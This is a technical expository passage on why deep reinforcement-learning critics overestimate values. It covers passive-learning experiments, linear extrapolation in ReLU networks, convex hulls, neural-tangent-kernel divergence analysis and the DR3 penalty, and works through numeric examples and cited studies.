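In the concurrent test, an agent failed on the same data that a matching agent learned from successfully. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney made this comparison a systematic method in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They paired two Double DQN agents with the same architecture but different initial weights. The active agent played Atari games and filled the replay buffer, while the passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order and played only for evaluation. The passive agent generally did much worse, a result they reproduced across 57 games.

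The two networks usually gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their greedy policies chose different actions in more than 75% of states on average. But strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games. An agent can choose badly by ranking actions wrongly, even if its values are not especially high.

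#### Changing the targets

To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues used the active agent's networks to choose the next action in the passive agent's targets, to estimate that action's value, or to do both. When they did both, the two agents trained on the same targets. The passive network then no longer overestimated relative to the active one, but outside the easiest games its scores improved only slightly. Bootstrapping therefore caused much of the overestimation but little of the poor play.

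In a "forked" version of the experiment, the passive agent started as a copy of a trained active agent, which then stopped learning and only generated data. In one variant, the passive network learned to predict the observed returns directly, without bootstrapping. It fitted the returns well for the actions in the data but made large errors on unusual actions, including some overestimates. An agent acting on these values performed far worse than the policy it had started from. The same happened when the network bootstrapped from the recorded next actions, so the maximum in the target can't fully explain the failure.

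#### Changing the data

The active agent occasionally takes a random action. When Ostrovski and colleagues raised the probability of a random action from 0.001 towards 0.1, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference, as they had expected, because such repeats should not add new actions to the data. Enlarging the passive agent's replay buffer from one million transitions to as many as four million delayed the agent's decline but did not prevent it.

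In the forked version with ordinary Q-learning, the passive agent started with a good policy and trained on fresh data from that policy, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. More of this data helps little because a single, nearly greedy policy keeps repeating the same choices. Performance declined more slowly when the agent trained on a frozen replay buffer, which held experience from several stages of the policy.

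#### Changing the network

On small control tasks, wider networks generally had a smaller gap between active and passive performance, and deeper ones had a larger gap. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that wide networks have less need to generalize from common actions to rare ones, but did not measure this directly.

In some of the Atari experiments, the two agents shared some of their five layers, and only the active agent trained the shared ones. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent played. When the passive agent trained only its own output layer, it matched the active agent. This suggests that much of the harm came from how the passive network's hidden layers generalized, although sharing layers also gave the passive agent features shaped by the active agent's experience.

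Training the passive network more often on each batch made it perform worse, so it was not simply learning too slowly. A different optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) improved both agents, but the gap between them remained.

#### Letting the passive agent act

When both agents played and the second learned from a mixture of the two buffers, the gap shrank substantially if 10% to 20% of the mixture was the second agent's own data, and disappeared at 50%.

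An agent's own data correct its overestimates because it tends to take the actions it overrates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an optimistic error can therefore be useful during online learning, since it sends the agent to places where it has little data. The greedy policy avoids underestimated actions, so the agent has to find those through exploration. Data collected by another agent test that agent's errors, which may differ from the learner's.

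The tandem results support this account, but the evidence is mostly game scores. A moderate amount of an agent's own experience restores good play, but the results don't establish how much this experience lowers the agent's value estimates.

### Unseen states in use

An estimate can also mislead an agent without being used in a target. Suppose a robot meets a cup lying on its side, a state it has not seen before. Gripping the rim is worth 3 and gripping the handle is worth 2, but the critic predicts 4 for the rim and 6 for the handle. The robot grips the handle and loses 1 in expected return. Errors in an unseen state can cause harm when they differ between actions, or when someone relies on the predicted value itself, for example to decide whether to let the robot act.

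One wrong choice can also lead to another unfamiliar state. Ostrovski and colleagues give this as part of the reason their agents trained without bootstrapping failed. Small errors changed the agents' behaviour, which took them into states where the training data were a poorer guide.

In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023) measured values separately for unusual patients. They trained agents on intensive-care records to recommend three ventilator settings. Each setting had seven possible ranges, giving 343 combined actions. Thirty-six variables, such as age, heart rate and blood values, described the patient. They compared Double DQN with DeepVent, an agent trained with Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the values of actions that the data do not support.

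A patient counted as out-of-distribution if at least one variable was in the top or bottom 1% when ventilation began. About a quarter of patients met this definition. For the evaluation, survival for 90 days earned +1, death earned −1 and there were no other rewards, so no return could exceed 1. Double DQN's mean initial value was above 1 for ordinary patients and even higher for out-of-distribution patients. DeepVent's mean initial value stayed below 1 and barely changed between the groups.

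A mean above 1 is certainly an overestimate. What caused it is less clear, for several reasons:

- A patient with 35 ordinary measurements and one extreme one counts as out-of-distribution. Kondrup and colleagues do not report removing such patients from the training data, so their states may have been unusual without being unseen.
- The values did not come from Double DQN's own critic. A separate network, trained on the same records, estimated how well each agent's policy would do. Its targets used the actions that the policy would choose, so it was open to extrapolation error too.
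- Double DQN often recommended settings that physicians rarely used, including breaths of more than 15 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight, where 4 to 8 is usually best. Evaluating such a policy means evaluating unfamiliar actions.

DeepVent's results suggest that the actions were the main cause, because its values remained plausible for the same patients under the same evaluation method. Unusual states may have made Double DQN's errors worse, but the study cannot separate the two effects. It also cannot show whether the overestimates caused the unsafe recommendations, as Kondrup and colleagues hypothesize, or how any patient would have fared under either agent.

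In *DeepEN*, a later study of feeding in intensive care, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked predicted values against real outcomes. They grouped held-out patients by the value predicted for the treatment they had received, and found that mortality fell steadily as predicted value rose. This is good evidence that the values rank patients sensibly, but the check would not detect values that were all too high by the same amount. It also provides little evidence about unfamiliar states, because the held-out patients were a random sample from the same hospital's records.

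Direct measurements on shifted states are scarce, even in recent work. One comes from training language models by reinforcement learning, where the state is a problem and the text written so far, and a critic predicts how well the attempt will turn out. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained a conventional critic and a generative critic, which produces its assessment as text, on the same collection of mathematics problems. It then tested both on easier problems, harder ones from the AIME24 competition, and science questions. The generative critic had a modestly lower squared error on familiar problems, and its advantage generally grew as the problems differed more from the training data, reaching a reduction of more than 50% on AIME24. This result shows that the type of critic affects accuracy on new states, but it does not show whether the errors were overestimates, because squared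 error does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

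## How ReLU networks predict values beyond the training data

In the robot example, a critic estimated the value of an untried action at 5.0, when its true value was 2.0. No training label had the value 5.0. The network produced it by extrapolating the function it had fitted to other inputs. Far enough from the data in any direction, a ReLU network's output changes linearly, and it may well increase.

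### Straight pieces

The small network written out earlier, Q(x) = 1 + 2 ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(2 − x), has three linear pieces. Below x = 1, only the second unit is active, so Q(x) = x − 1. Between 1 and 2, both units are active, so Q(x) = 3x − 3. Above 2, only the first unit is active, so Q(x) = 2x − 1. This last piece continues without bending, so the network predicts 199 at x = 100.

Deep networks work the same way. As long as the same units stay active, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to a single formula, Q(x) = V·x + a. V and a change when a unit switches on or off. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out V and a for any number of layers. They note that networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections are also piecewise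 linear, so the argument applies to the networks used to play Atari games.

Each pattern of active units occupies a region of the input space that has flat sides and is convex, so a straight line between two points in the region stays inside it. A ray from the origin that leaves a region therefore can't return to it. Since a network has finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from there the prediction changes linearly with distance along the ray. In a network with one hidden layer, unit i receives t(wᵢ·x) + bᵢ at the point tx on the ray. This input changes sign at most once, at t = −bᵢ/(wᵢ·x), so no unit switches on or off beyond the largest of these values of t.

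This argument does not limit how far the last bend can be from the data. It could be a million units away, and then the final straight line would hardly matter in practice.

### A critic with one action

Take a critic for a single continuous action between −1 and 1, with a dataset that contains only actions from −0.5 to 0.5. At the upper edge of the data, the fitted function has the value 1 and the slope 2. If it doesn't bend again, its prediction at action 1 is

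1 + 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.

The true value there might be 2, or it might be 0 if the return peaks at action 0.5 and then falls as steeply as it rose. Both possibilities fit every recorded action, so collecting more data from the same range would not help distinguish them.

In the second case, the best possible action is worth 1, but an actor trained on this critic moves to action 1, where the prediction is highest. With no reward and γ = 0.99, the target becomes 1.98. The best action would have given a target of 0.99, and the action the actor selected has a true value of 0.

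### How soon the straight line begins

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, under certain conditions, a ReLU network's predictions start to follow a straight line fairly soon beyond the training data. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The NTK measures how strongly a training update at one input changes the prediction at another. The NTK regime is an idealized setting in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps.

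Choose any direction v from the origin and move out to the point tv. For any further step h > 0, the theorem gives

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βᵥh as t → ∞,

where the slope βᵥ is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The measured slope comes within ε of βᵥ once t is of the order of 1/ε. In other words, the deviation from a straight line shrinks at the rate O(1/t), so going ten times as far reduces the bound on it to a tenth.

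Real critics meet none of these conditions exactly, because they have finite width, usually more layers, and targets that change during training. The theorem also doesn't establish the one-action example's assumption that βᵥ equals the slope at the edge of the data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) provide better support for that assumption in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They fitted ordinary ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, and the networks typically continued the local trend near the boundary of the data. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks of any depth, some finite dataset makes the average prediction grow without bound. This extends the theory to deeper networks, but only for specially constructed data.

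In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) derives quadratic rather than linear extrapolation for test points very close to the origin. The neural tangent kernel varies across the input space, so measuring an action from a different zero point can also change how the network extrapolates.

### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues checked the theorem on ordinary networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. They trained these on simple nonlinear functions, using over 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded about 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training region out to ten times its range, and fitted a straight line to them.

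R² measures the fit as the share of the variation that the line accounts for. More than 96% of the R² values were above 0.99, a strict threshold, since a parabola sampled over the same stretch would have an R² of only about 0.95. But R² could still be high over such a long stretch if there were a small bend close to the data, where bounded actions lie.

Straight-line predictions are correct only if the true function is straight along rays from the origin. Xu and colleagues compared several target functions:

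| True function | Extrapolation outside the training range |
|---|---|
| Linear | Accurate across many settings |
| Sum of absolute values | Accurate with suitable settings |
| Quadratic | Failed |
| Cosine | Failed |
| Square root | Failed |

The sum of absolute values bends at the origin but is straight along every ray, because doubling the input doubles the sum.

A straight-line continuation predicts too low a value for a function that curves upwards and too high a value for one that curves downwards. If a network learns x² up to x = 1 and keeps the slope it has there, which is 2, it predicts 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. If it learns √x up to x = 1, the slope there is 0.5, and it predicts 2.5 at x = 4, where the true value is 2. An action value that levels off or peaks just outside the data curves downwards, so a straight continuation overestimates it.

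A network can extrapolate even a linear function badly if its training data are too narrow. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network in the NTK regime learns a linear target everywhere, given enough examples, if the training distribution covers all directions from the origin. Errors were much larger when they held one training input constant or restricted some to one sign. Robot data could easily have such gaps, for example if one joint never moved or a motor only pushed forward.

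### Overconfident classifiers

Hein and colleagues used the same geometry to prove that, far along a ray, a classifier's probability for one class approaches 1 unless two class scores have the same slope. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. Far along a ray, each score changes linearly with distance, so the difference between the score with the largest slope and every other score grows without limit.

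If the scores of two classes start at the same value and rise at slopes 3 and 2, they differ by α at distance α, and the leading class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−α)). This probability is 0.73 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 5 and 0.99995 at distance 10, so the classifier becomes almost certain about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. The proof holds for almost every direction if no region gives two classes exactly the same weights V. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

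Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect on one-dimensional data in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. An ordinary classifier's scores keep growing with distance from the training examples. To prevent this from producing high confidence, they add an "unfamiliar" class whose score uses squared features, so it eventually exceeds the other classes' scores, which grow linearly.

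A critic's outputs extrapolate in the same way, but extrapolation that makes a classifier overconfident need not make a critic overestimate. Scores with slopes of −2 and −3 make a classifier as confident as scores with slopes of 3 and 2, because the gap between them grows at the same rate. A critic whose outputs fell like this would predict ever lower values, so extrapolation alone does not explain why the errors that affect learning tend to be upward.

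### Why upward trends win

That explanation is again the maximum. Fakoor and colleagues' point that errors averaging zero still inflate the maximum applies to extrapolated slopes as well.

As in the earlier example, actions range from −1 to 1 and the data covers −0.5 to 0.5, but now every action is worth exactly 1. The critic fits the data correctly, but beyond each edge of the data its prediction either rises or falls by 2 per unit of distance, with equal probability and independently of the other edge. At action 1 it predicts either 2 or 0, which average to the correct value of 1, and the same is true at −1.

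The highest prediction over all actions is 2 if either side rises, because the agent can choose the action at the end of the range. If both sides fall, it is 1, because the agent can still choose an action inside the data. At least one side rises in three cases out of four, so the average maximum is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75.

### The corner of the box

Robots usually have several action dimensions, each with its own limits, so the allowed actions form a box. If each of the d dimensions runs from −1 to 1 and the critic is linear over the box, then

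Q(a) = q₀ + g₁a₁ + … + g_d a_d,

where q₀ is the prediction at the centre. To make this as large as possible, set each aᵢ to 1 if its slope gᵢ is positive and to −1 if it is negative. The result is a corner of the box, with the value

max Q(a) = q₀ + |g₁| + … + |g_d|.

With slopes of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the corner with the highest prediction is (1, −1, 1), at 1.0 above the centre. If the data fill only the inner box from −0.5 to 0.5, at least half of this increase is extrapolation.

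A linear trend adds nothing to the average over the whole box, because its contributions at opposite points cancel. The maximum depends on the absolute values of the slopes, so slopes of either sign increase it. If the slopes are random errors from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the value at the highest corner exceeds the value at the centre by about 0.8dσ on average, where d is the number of dimensions. For σ = 0.1, this excess is about 0.24 in three dimensions and 1.6 in twenty.

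An actor follows the critic's gradient, so it doesn't have to try the corners of the action space one by one (an arm with seven joints already has 128). On a linear stretch the gradient is the same everywhere, so each step pushes the action further in the same direction until it reaches the limits. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) observed in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* that the maximizing action always shifted to the border of the action set. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) points out that a rising trend in one dimension can be enough to select an unintended action.

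In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave a two-dimensional demonstration that has become a common illustration of the problem. They drew inputs from a disc of radius 0.5, labelled each with its distance from the centre, and found that a two-layer ReLU network extrapolated without bound outside the disc. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* repeats the test with a three-layer network, treating the square from −1 to 1 as the allowed actions, and describes the result as catastrophic overestimation. But the true function also keeps rising outside the disc, from 0.5 at the edge to 1.41 at the corners of the square, so a rising prediction is not in itself an overestimate. The example is better evidence of unbounded growth than of error.

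### Inside and outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a dataset contains every weighted average of its points. If a dataset contains only the actions −0.5 and 0.5, then the unseen action 0.2 is inside the hull and 0.8 is outside it. Extrapolation, as used so far, happens only outside the hull.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, compared the two kinds of unseen input in a simple task. An agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 in steps of up to 1 and earns more the closer it gets to 10. With several differently shaped datasets, the critic's errors tended to be low inside the hull or near its boundary. They also proved, in the NTK regime, that the critic's value at an input x differs from its value at the nearest data point by at most

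C(√m √d + 2d),

where d is the distance between the two points, m is the length of the shorter of the two input vectors and C is a constant. With m = 1, increasing d from 0.1 to 1 makes this limit almost six times as large. Inside the hull, d can't exceed the hull's diameter, while outside it can keep growing. The bound compares one prediction of the critic with another, so it guarantees nothing about the true value.

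Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, extend the region they consider safe to include a band around the hull. They set the band's width to the largest distance between any point in the hull and its nearest data point. Beyond this band, the fixed limit no longer applies. Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, use distance alone, and treat an action as out-of-distribution only if it is far from the actions recorded in that state. This helps when the data have a hole in the middle, because a point there is inside the hull but may be far from any example.

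The hull is a less useful guide in high dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of a dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. They tested this on three image collections, using features from a trained network. At least 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images when they used 10 features, but at most 14% were when they used 30. Networks often classify images outside the hull well, so being outside it doesn't by itself make a prediction bad.

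For a critic, the hull is most informative when it covers only a few action dimensions in one state. But when states are continuous, a dataset may contain only one action for any exact state, and the hull of one action is a single point. Any practical version therefore has to pool actions from similar states, and the result depends on which states count as similar.

### Bounded inputs and images

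Xu's theorem and Hein's both concern inputs that move ever further away, but actions and pixel values have limits. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In the one-action example, the excess was 1 at the limit, and it could not grow while the function stayed fixed. Linear extrapolation can therefore supply an initial overestimate, but for bounded inputs it can't produce divergence unless the slopes grow from one update to the next.

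Unfamiliar images may even have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions tended to approach a constant, close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. With squared error, this is the average training label. They found that unfamiliar inputs produced smaller values in the later layers, so the network's constant biases dominated the output. This is compatible with Hein's theorem, which concerns inputs moving outward along a ray. A rotated or noisy image is a different pattern of similar size, and may match the learned features poorly.

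Some of their networks closely resembled a DQN for a task that lasts a single step. They predicted the reward for each action, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that predicts these averages for unfamiliar images would cautiously abstain.

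This finding limits how far the linear argument extends to unfamiliar game screens, but a critic that reverts to the average target can still overestimate, for example by predicting an average of 10 for an unfamiliar state worth 2. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. An actor's search for high predictions is more like this deliberate alteration than like random noise.

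### When the action is not an input

In a DQN, the action only selects the output weights and the constant, as in the simple critic of *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026). This means no line connects a familiar action to an unfamiliar one, so the corner argument does not apply.

Extrapolation can still happen across states. Suppose the state is a single number, and the dataset contains "right" only in states from −0.5 to 0.5 but "left" in all states. If the output for "right" has value 1 and slope 2 at state 0.5, it may predict 2 at state 1, which is familiar because the dataset contains "left" there. But the output may not follow a straight line between those states, because the two outputs share hidden units and training on "left" can add bends there. Xu's theorem is therefore of little use for predicting how a DQN values an untried action in a familiar state.

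Actor-critic methods are more exposed to extrapolation error because their critics take the action as an input. *For SALE* (2023) examined a critic that also takes learned encodings of the state and of the state-action pair. Changing the action-dependent inputs while keeping the state encoding fixed could make the critic's value estimates more or less stable. The paper identified these inputs as the main contributors to extrapolation error.

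### Errors between data points

Linear extrapolation can't explain the polynomial experiment of van Hasselt and colleagues, because every gap lay between samples. If a critic with one input joined neighbouring data points by straight lines, no prediction between two points could exceed the higher of their values. That prediction could still be too high if the true value dips between them. For example, a dataset might contain only drivers who approached a tree, steered left or right, and earned 1 each time. Driving straight on lies between these two actions, inside the hull, so a straight line also gives it the value 1, even though the car would hit the tree.

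A flexible network's predictions can also bend upwards between data points, for example because it has fitted noise in the labels. The maximum then tends to select these bends. If bootstrapping has already inflated the labels on both sides of a gap, even a straight line between them will be too high.

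## How training on known inputs raises values elsewhere

An overestimate from extrapolation is bounded only while the fitted function stays fixed, and every training update changes that function. A network computes all its predictions from the same weights, so an update that raises the value of a recorded action usually raises the values of unrecorded actions too. If the next training target uses one of those values, the target rises along with the recorded action's value, sometimes by more.

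### A critic with one weight

The smallest critic that shows this has one weight w and predicts Q(x) = wφ(x), where the feature φ(x) is a fixed number that describes the input. The dataset holds one transition. The recorded state and action have feature 1, so their predicted value is w. The greedy action in the next state has feature 2, so its predicted value is 2w. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0.

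With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is 0.8w above the prediction. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w.

The prediction has risen by 0.08w, but the target has risen by 0.144w, so the gap between them has widened. After 100 updates the weight is about 2,200 times its starting value, so predictions that began at 1 and 2 are now about 2,200 and 4,400.

If both features are 1, the target is 0.9w and each update multiplies the weight w by 0.99. After 100 updates, the weight is 37% of its starting value.

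A negative weight would grow in magnitude just as fast if the target always used the action with feature 2. Suppose the next state also has an action with feature 0, whose predicted value is always 0. When w is positive, the maximum is still 2w, so the overestimate keeps growing. When w is negative, the maximum is 0, and each update multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the underestimate shrinks towards 0.

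The example goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in 1997. A target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. If the learner computes targets from a copy of w that it refreshes every 50 updates, w climbs to almost 1.8 times the copy before each refresh. Over 100 updates, w grows about 3.2-fold, compared with 2,200-fold without a target network.

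### The neural tangent kernel

In a network with many weights, gradients take the place of the features. Suppose the target for input x is δ above the prediction. The update changes the weights by αδ∇Q(x), and for small steps the prediction at any other input x' changes by

αδ k(x, x'), where k(x, x') = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x').

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), k, is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs. In the one-weight critic, the gradient is the feature, so k is 1 × 1 = 1 for the recorded pair with itself and 1 × 2 = 2 for the recorded pair with the next pair.

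The small network from the first section, Q(x) = 1 + 2 ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(2 − x), shows what happens to the kernel further out. For any x above 2, where only the first hidden unit is active, the derivatives are 1 for the output constant, x − 1 for the unit's output weight, 2x for its input weight and 2 for its bias. At x = 3 they are 1, 2, 6 and 2, so

k(3, x) = 1 + 2(x − 1) + 12x + 4 = 14x + 3.

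The kernel is 45 at x = 3 and 143 at x = 10, so an update that raises the prediction at 3 by 0.45 raises the prediction at 10 by 1.43. At x = 0 the other hidden unit is active, and the only parameter this input shares with x = 3 is the output constant. The kernel there is 1, so the prediction rises by only 0.01.

On a linear piece, a small change in slope has a larger effect further out, so the kernel grows with distance. Yue and colleagues prove that it grows without limit along a ray for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In a network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units, they found that a change in the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) moved the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Layer normalization keeps the kernel bounded.

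The error can grow even if bounded actions never lie as far from the data as (4, 4) does from (0.1, 0.2). For a single transition, it grows whenever γk(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x), where x* is the state-action pair that supplies the target. At γ = 0.99, the prediction at x* only has to move about 1% more than the prediction at x for this to happen.

### Many transitions at once

In a real dataset, an update on one transition can change the targets of all the others. Yue and colleagues describe these effects with a single matrix. Let X be the list of recorded state-action pairs, and X* the list of greedy next pairs used to compute their targets. Let u be the list of errors, each a prediction minus its target. G(X, X) is the table of kernel values among the recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) is the table between the greedy pairs and the recorded ones.

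A small gradient step with learning rate η changes the predictions by −ηG(X, X)u and the targets by −ηγG(X*, X)u. Subtracting gives the new errors:

u ← (I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves u as it is. For the one-weight critic, A is the single number 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 gives the factor of 1.08.

An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors that A rescales without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, errors with that pattern grow at every step. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM) and the growth self-excitation.

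Transitions can excite each other even if none of them raises its own target. Take two recorded pairs with kernel value 1 with themselves and 0 with each other. Suppose that training on either one leaves its own target alone but raises the value behind the other's target 1.5 times as much as its own prediction. With γ = 0.9,

A = [ −1, 1.35 ; 1.35, −1 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. If the two errors are equal, A multiplies them by −1 + 1.35 = 0.35, so they grow. If they are equal and opposite, the factor is −2.35 and they shrink. Either transition would be harmless in a dataset of its own.

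This equation describes one step. To predict a whole training run, Yue and colleagues assume that after some point the greedy actions stop changing and the kernel keeps its direction, so its entries stay in the same proportions to one another. They also assume a very small learning rate and targets computed from the current network rather than from a slowly updated copy. In theory, a constant kernel requires an infinitely wide network, but Yue and colleagues found that ordinary three-layer networks reached a steady kernel direction in all their tests on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets.

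They could not explain why training arrives at this state, but their explanation of why it lasts is more convincing. Diverging critics assign the highest values to actions at the border of the allowed range, which also have the largest total kernel value with the dataset. Each update therefore raises the values of these actions the most, and they remain the greedy actions.

### Forecasting the growth

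A linear critic has a constant kernel, so its errors grow exponentially, whereas a deeper network's kernel grows with its weights. Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network by c multiplies the output by c^L and the kernel by c^(2L − 2), provided the biases are negligible. Yue and colleagues checked this on a three-layer network taken from a diverging run. With c = 5, the output grew 124.99-fold and the kernel 624.99-fold, compared with 125 and 625 under exact scaling.

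With plain gradient descent, growth is therefore faster than exponential and should reach infinity after a finite number of steps. For a two-layer network, the errors at step t grow in proportion to

1/(1 − Cληt),

where λ is the SEEM and C is a constant. The inverse of the error should thus fall to zero in a straight line.

The test used a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane in steps of 0.01 and never receives a reward, so every true value is 0. The dataset held 100 random state-action pairs, and the discount factor was 0.99. A straight line fitted to the inverse error between steps 450 and 500 reached zero at step 605, which predicted that the error would become infinite there. Over the fitted steps, the line implied that the size of the error vector rose only from about 4.5 to 6.7. As training continued, the network's outputs and weights stopped being valid numbers at step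 605.

Most critics train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients so that, in a steady run, each weight moves by about the same amount at every update, however large its gradient is. The weights then grow linearly with time, and the predictions of a critic with L layers grow as the L-th power of time. Growth is cubic for a three-layer critic, so doubling the number of updates after the critical point makes the values eight times as large. The D4RL runs followed this pattern closely.

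The discount factor multiplies the part of A that drives the growth, so a higher γ should make divergence more likely. In tests with different discount factors, the runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose predictions eventually exceeded one million.

Within a run, SEEM usually surged just as the values rose, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as an early warning. SEEM also depends somewhat on how one scales the kernel. In one maze run, only one of its two versions surged when the predictions rose, while the other stayed low. The crash forecast is more impressive because it came about a hundred steps in advance, but that was on a toy task with plain gradient descent.

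### An earlier analysis with the same kernel

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, had already used the NTK to analyse Q-learning. They follow the values of all state-action pairs, including those missing from the data. Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina (2020), in *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines*, use the same decomposition, which one can write as

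change in Q(x') ≈ α × average over the data of k(x', x)[y(x) − Q(x)],

where y(x) is the target for x. The kernel spreads each error to other pairs, the average depends on which pairs the dataset contains, and the target brings in the critic's own predictions.

Achiam and colleagues give a condition under which this update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of Q-values closer together and so leads to a single stable solution. The data must cover every pair, and the kernel values between different pairs must be tiny. Weighted by how often each pair occurs, the influence of all other pairs on a given pair must add up to less than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of that pair's influence on itself, which is about half of one percent at γ = 0.99. Practically no neural network meets this condition, and many still learn well, so failing it doesn't mean that a critic will diverge.

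Achiam and colleagues also describe a feedback loop like Fakoor and colleagues' "vicious cycle", and add that it depends on how strongly the network generalizes. If the network generalizes little, its estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data stay near their initial values. These estimates may be wrong, but they don't diverge.

The PreQN algorithm was designed to test this idea. It computes the kernel within each batch and adjusts the errors so that updates on different transitions interfere with each other as little as possible. It learned stably on standard simulated-robot tasks without a target network or a second critic, and scored near or above the best methods of the time. This is good evidence that generalization between inputs contributes to instability, though PreQN corrects it only among the state-action pairs in a batch, which usually don't include the greedy next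 actions.

Generalization can also make a critic inaccurate without making its values diverge. Andrews and colleagues trained a DQN to control a traffic light at a crossing with two short queues, a task small enough to compute the optimal Q-values exactly. After a million iterations, all 32 learned values in their published sample were above the optimum. In one state, the learned value of leaving the light unchanged was −775, while the optimal value was −1,438. Training on a state-action pair moved its value in the right direction on average, but updates on other pairs kept disturbing it. The true values were far below zero, so some of the excess may have remained from the start of training, but the gap was no longer closing.

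### When consecutive features become alike

Neither analysis explains why the kernel between a recorded pair and its successor should be large in the first place. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, propose that training itself makes it so. They trained critics on 1% of the stored experience of a DQN on two Atari games, and measured the inner product φ(s, a) · φ(s', a') between the last-layer features of consecutive pairs. Four methods differed in their training labels:

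| Training label | Feature inner products |
|---|---|
| Observed return, no bootstrapping | Low and stable |
| Bootstrapping from the recorded next action | Low and stable |
| Bootstrapping from actions sampled from a model of the data-collecting policy | Kept rising |
| Bootstrapping from the greedy action | Kept rising |

The data-collecting policy might well have taken the sampled actions, so even an ordinary action can cause the effect if training never corrects its value directly. In both cases where the inner products rose, the average Q-value stabilized, at least at first, so the rise was not merely a side effect of exploding values.

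Kumar and colleagues explain the rise by the random noise in gradient descent. An overparameterized network can fit its targets with many different settings of the weights, and the noise makes some of them more stable than others. Under a simple model of the noise, training drifts towards settings that make

Σ [k(x, x) − γk(x, x')]

small, where the sum runs over the transitions and x' is the next pair. Supervised learning has only the first term, which keeps gradients small. Bootstrapping adds the second, which rewards a large kernel between consecutive pairs. If each next pair also occurs in the data as a recorded pair, the first term holds the second in check.

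This sum is minus the total of the diagonal entries of A, so the drift is towards the kind of matrix that makes errors grow. Kumar and colleagues prove that linear learning can't converge if the sum of the feature inner products of consecutive pairs is at least 1/γ times the sum of the inner products of the recorded pairs with themselves. The one-weight critic meets this condition, since 2 is more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. The condition isn't necessary, because in the example with two transitions the errors grow even though the inner products of consecutive pairs add up to zero.

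The paper's remedy, also called DR3, adds a penalty on these inner products to the training loss. Across 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, it raised the average score over training from 78.1 to 105.7 for Conservative Q-Learning and from 25.9 to 60.2 for REM, a method that uses several Q-functions.

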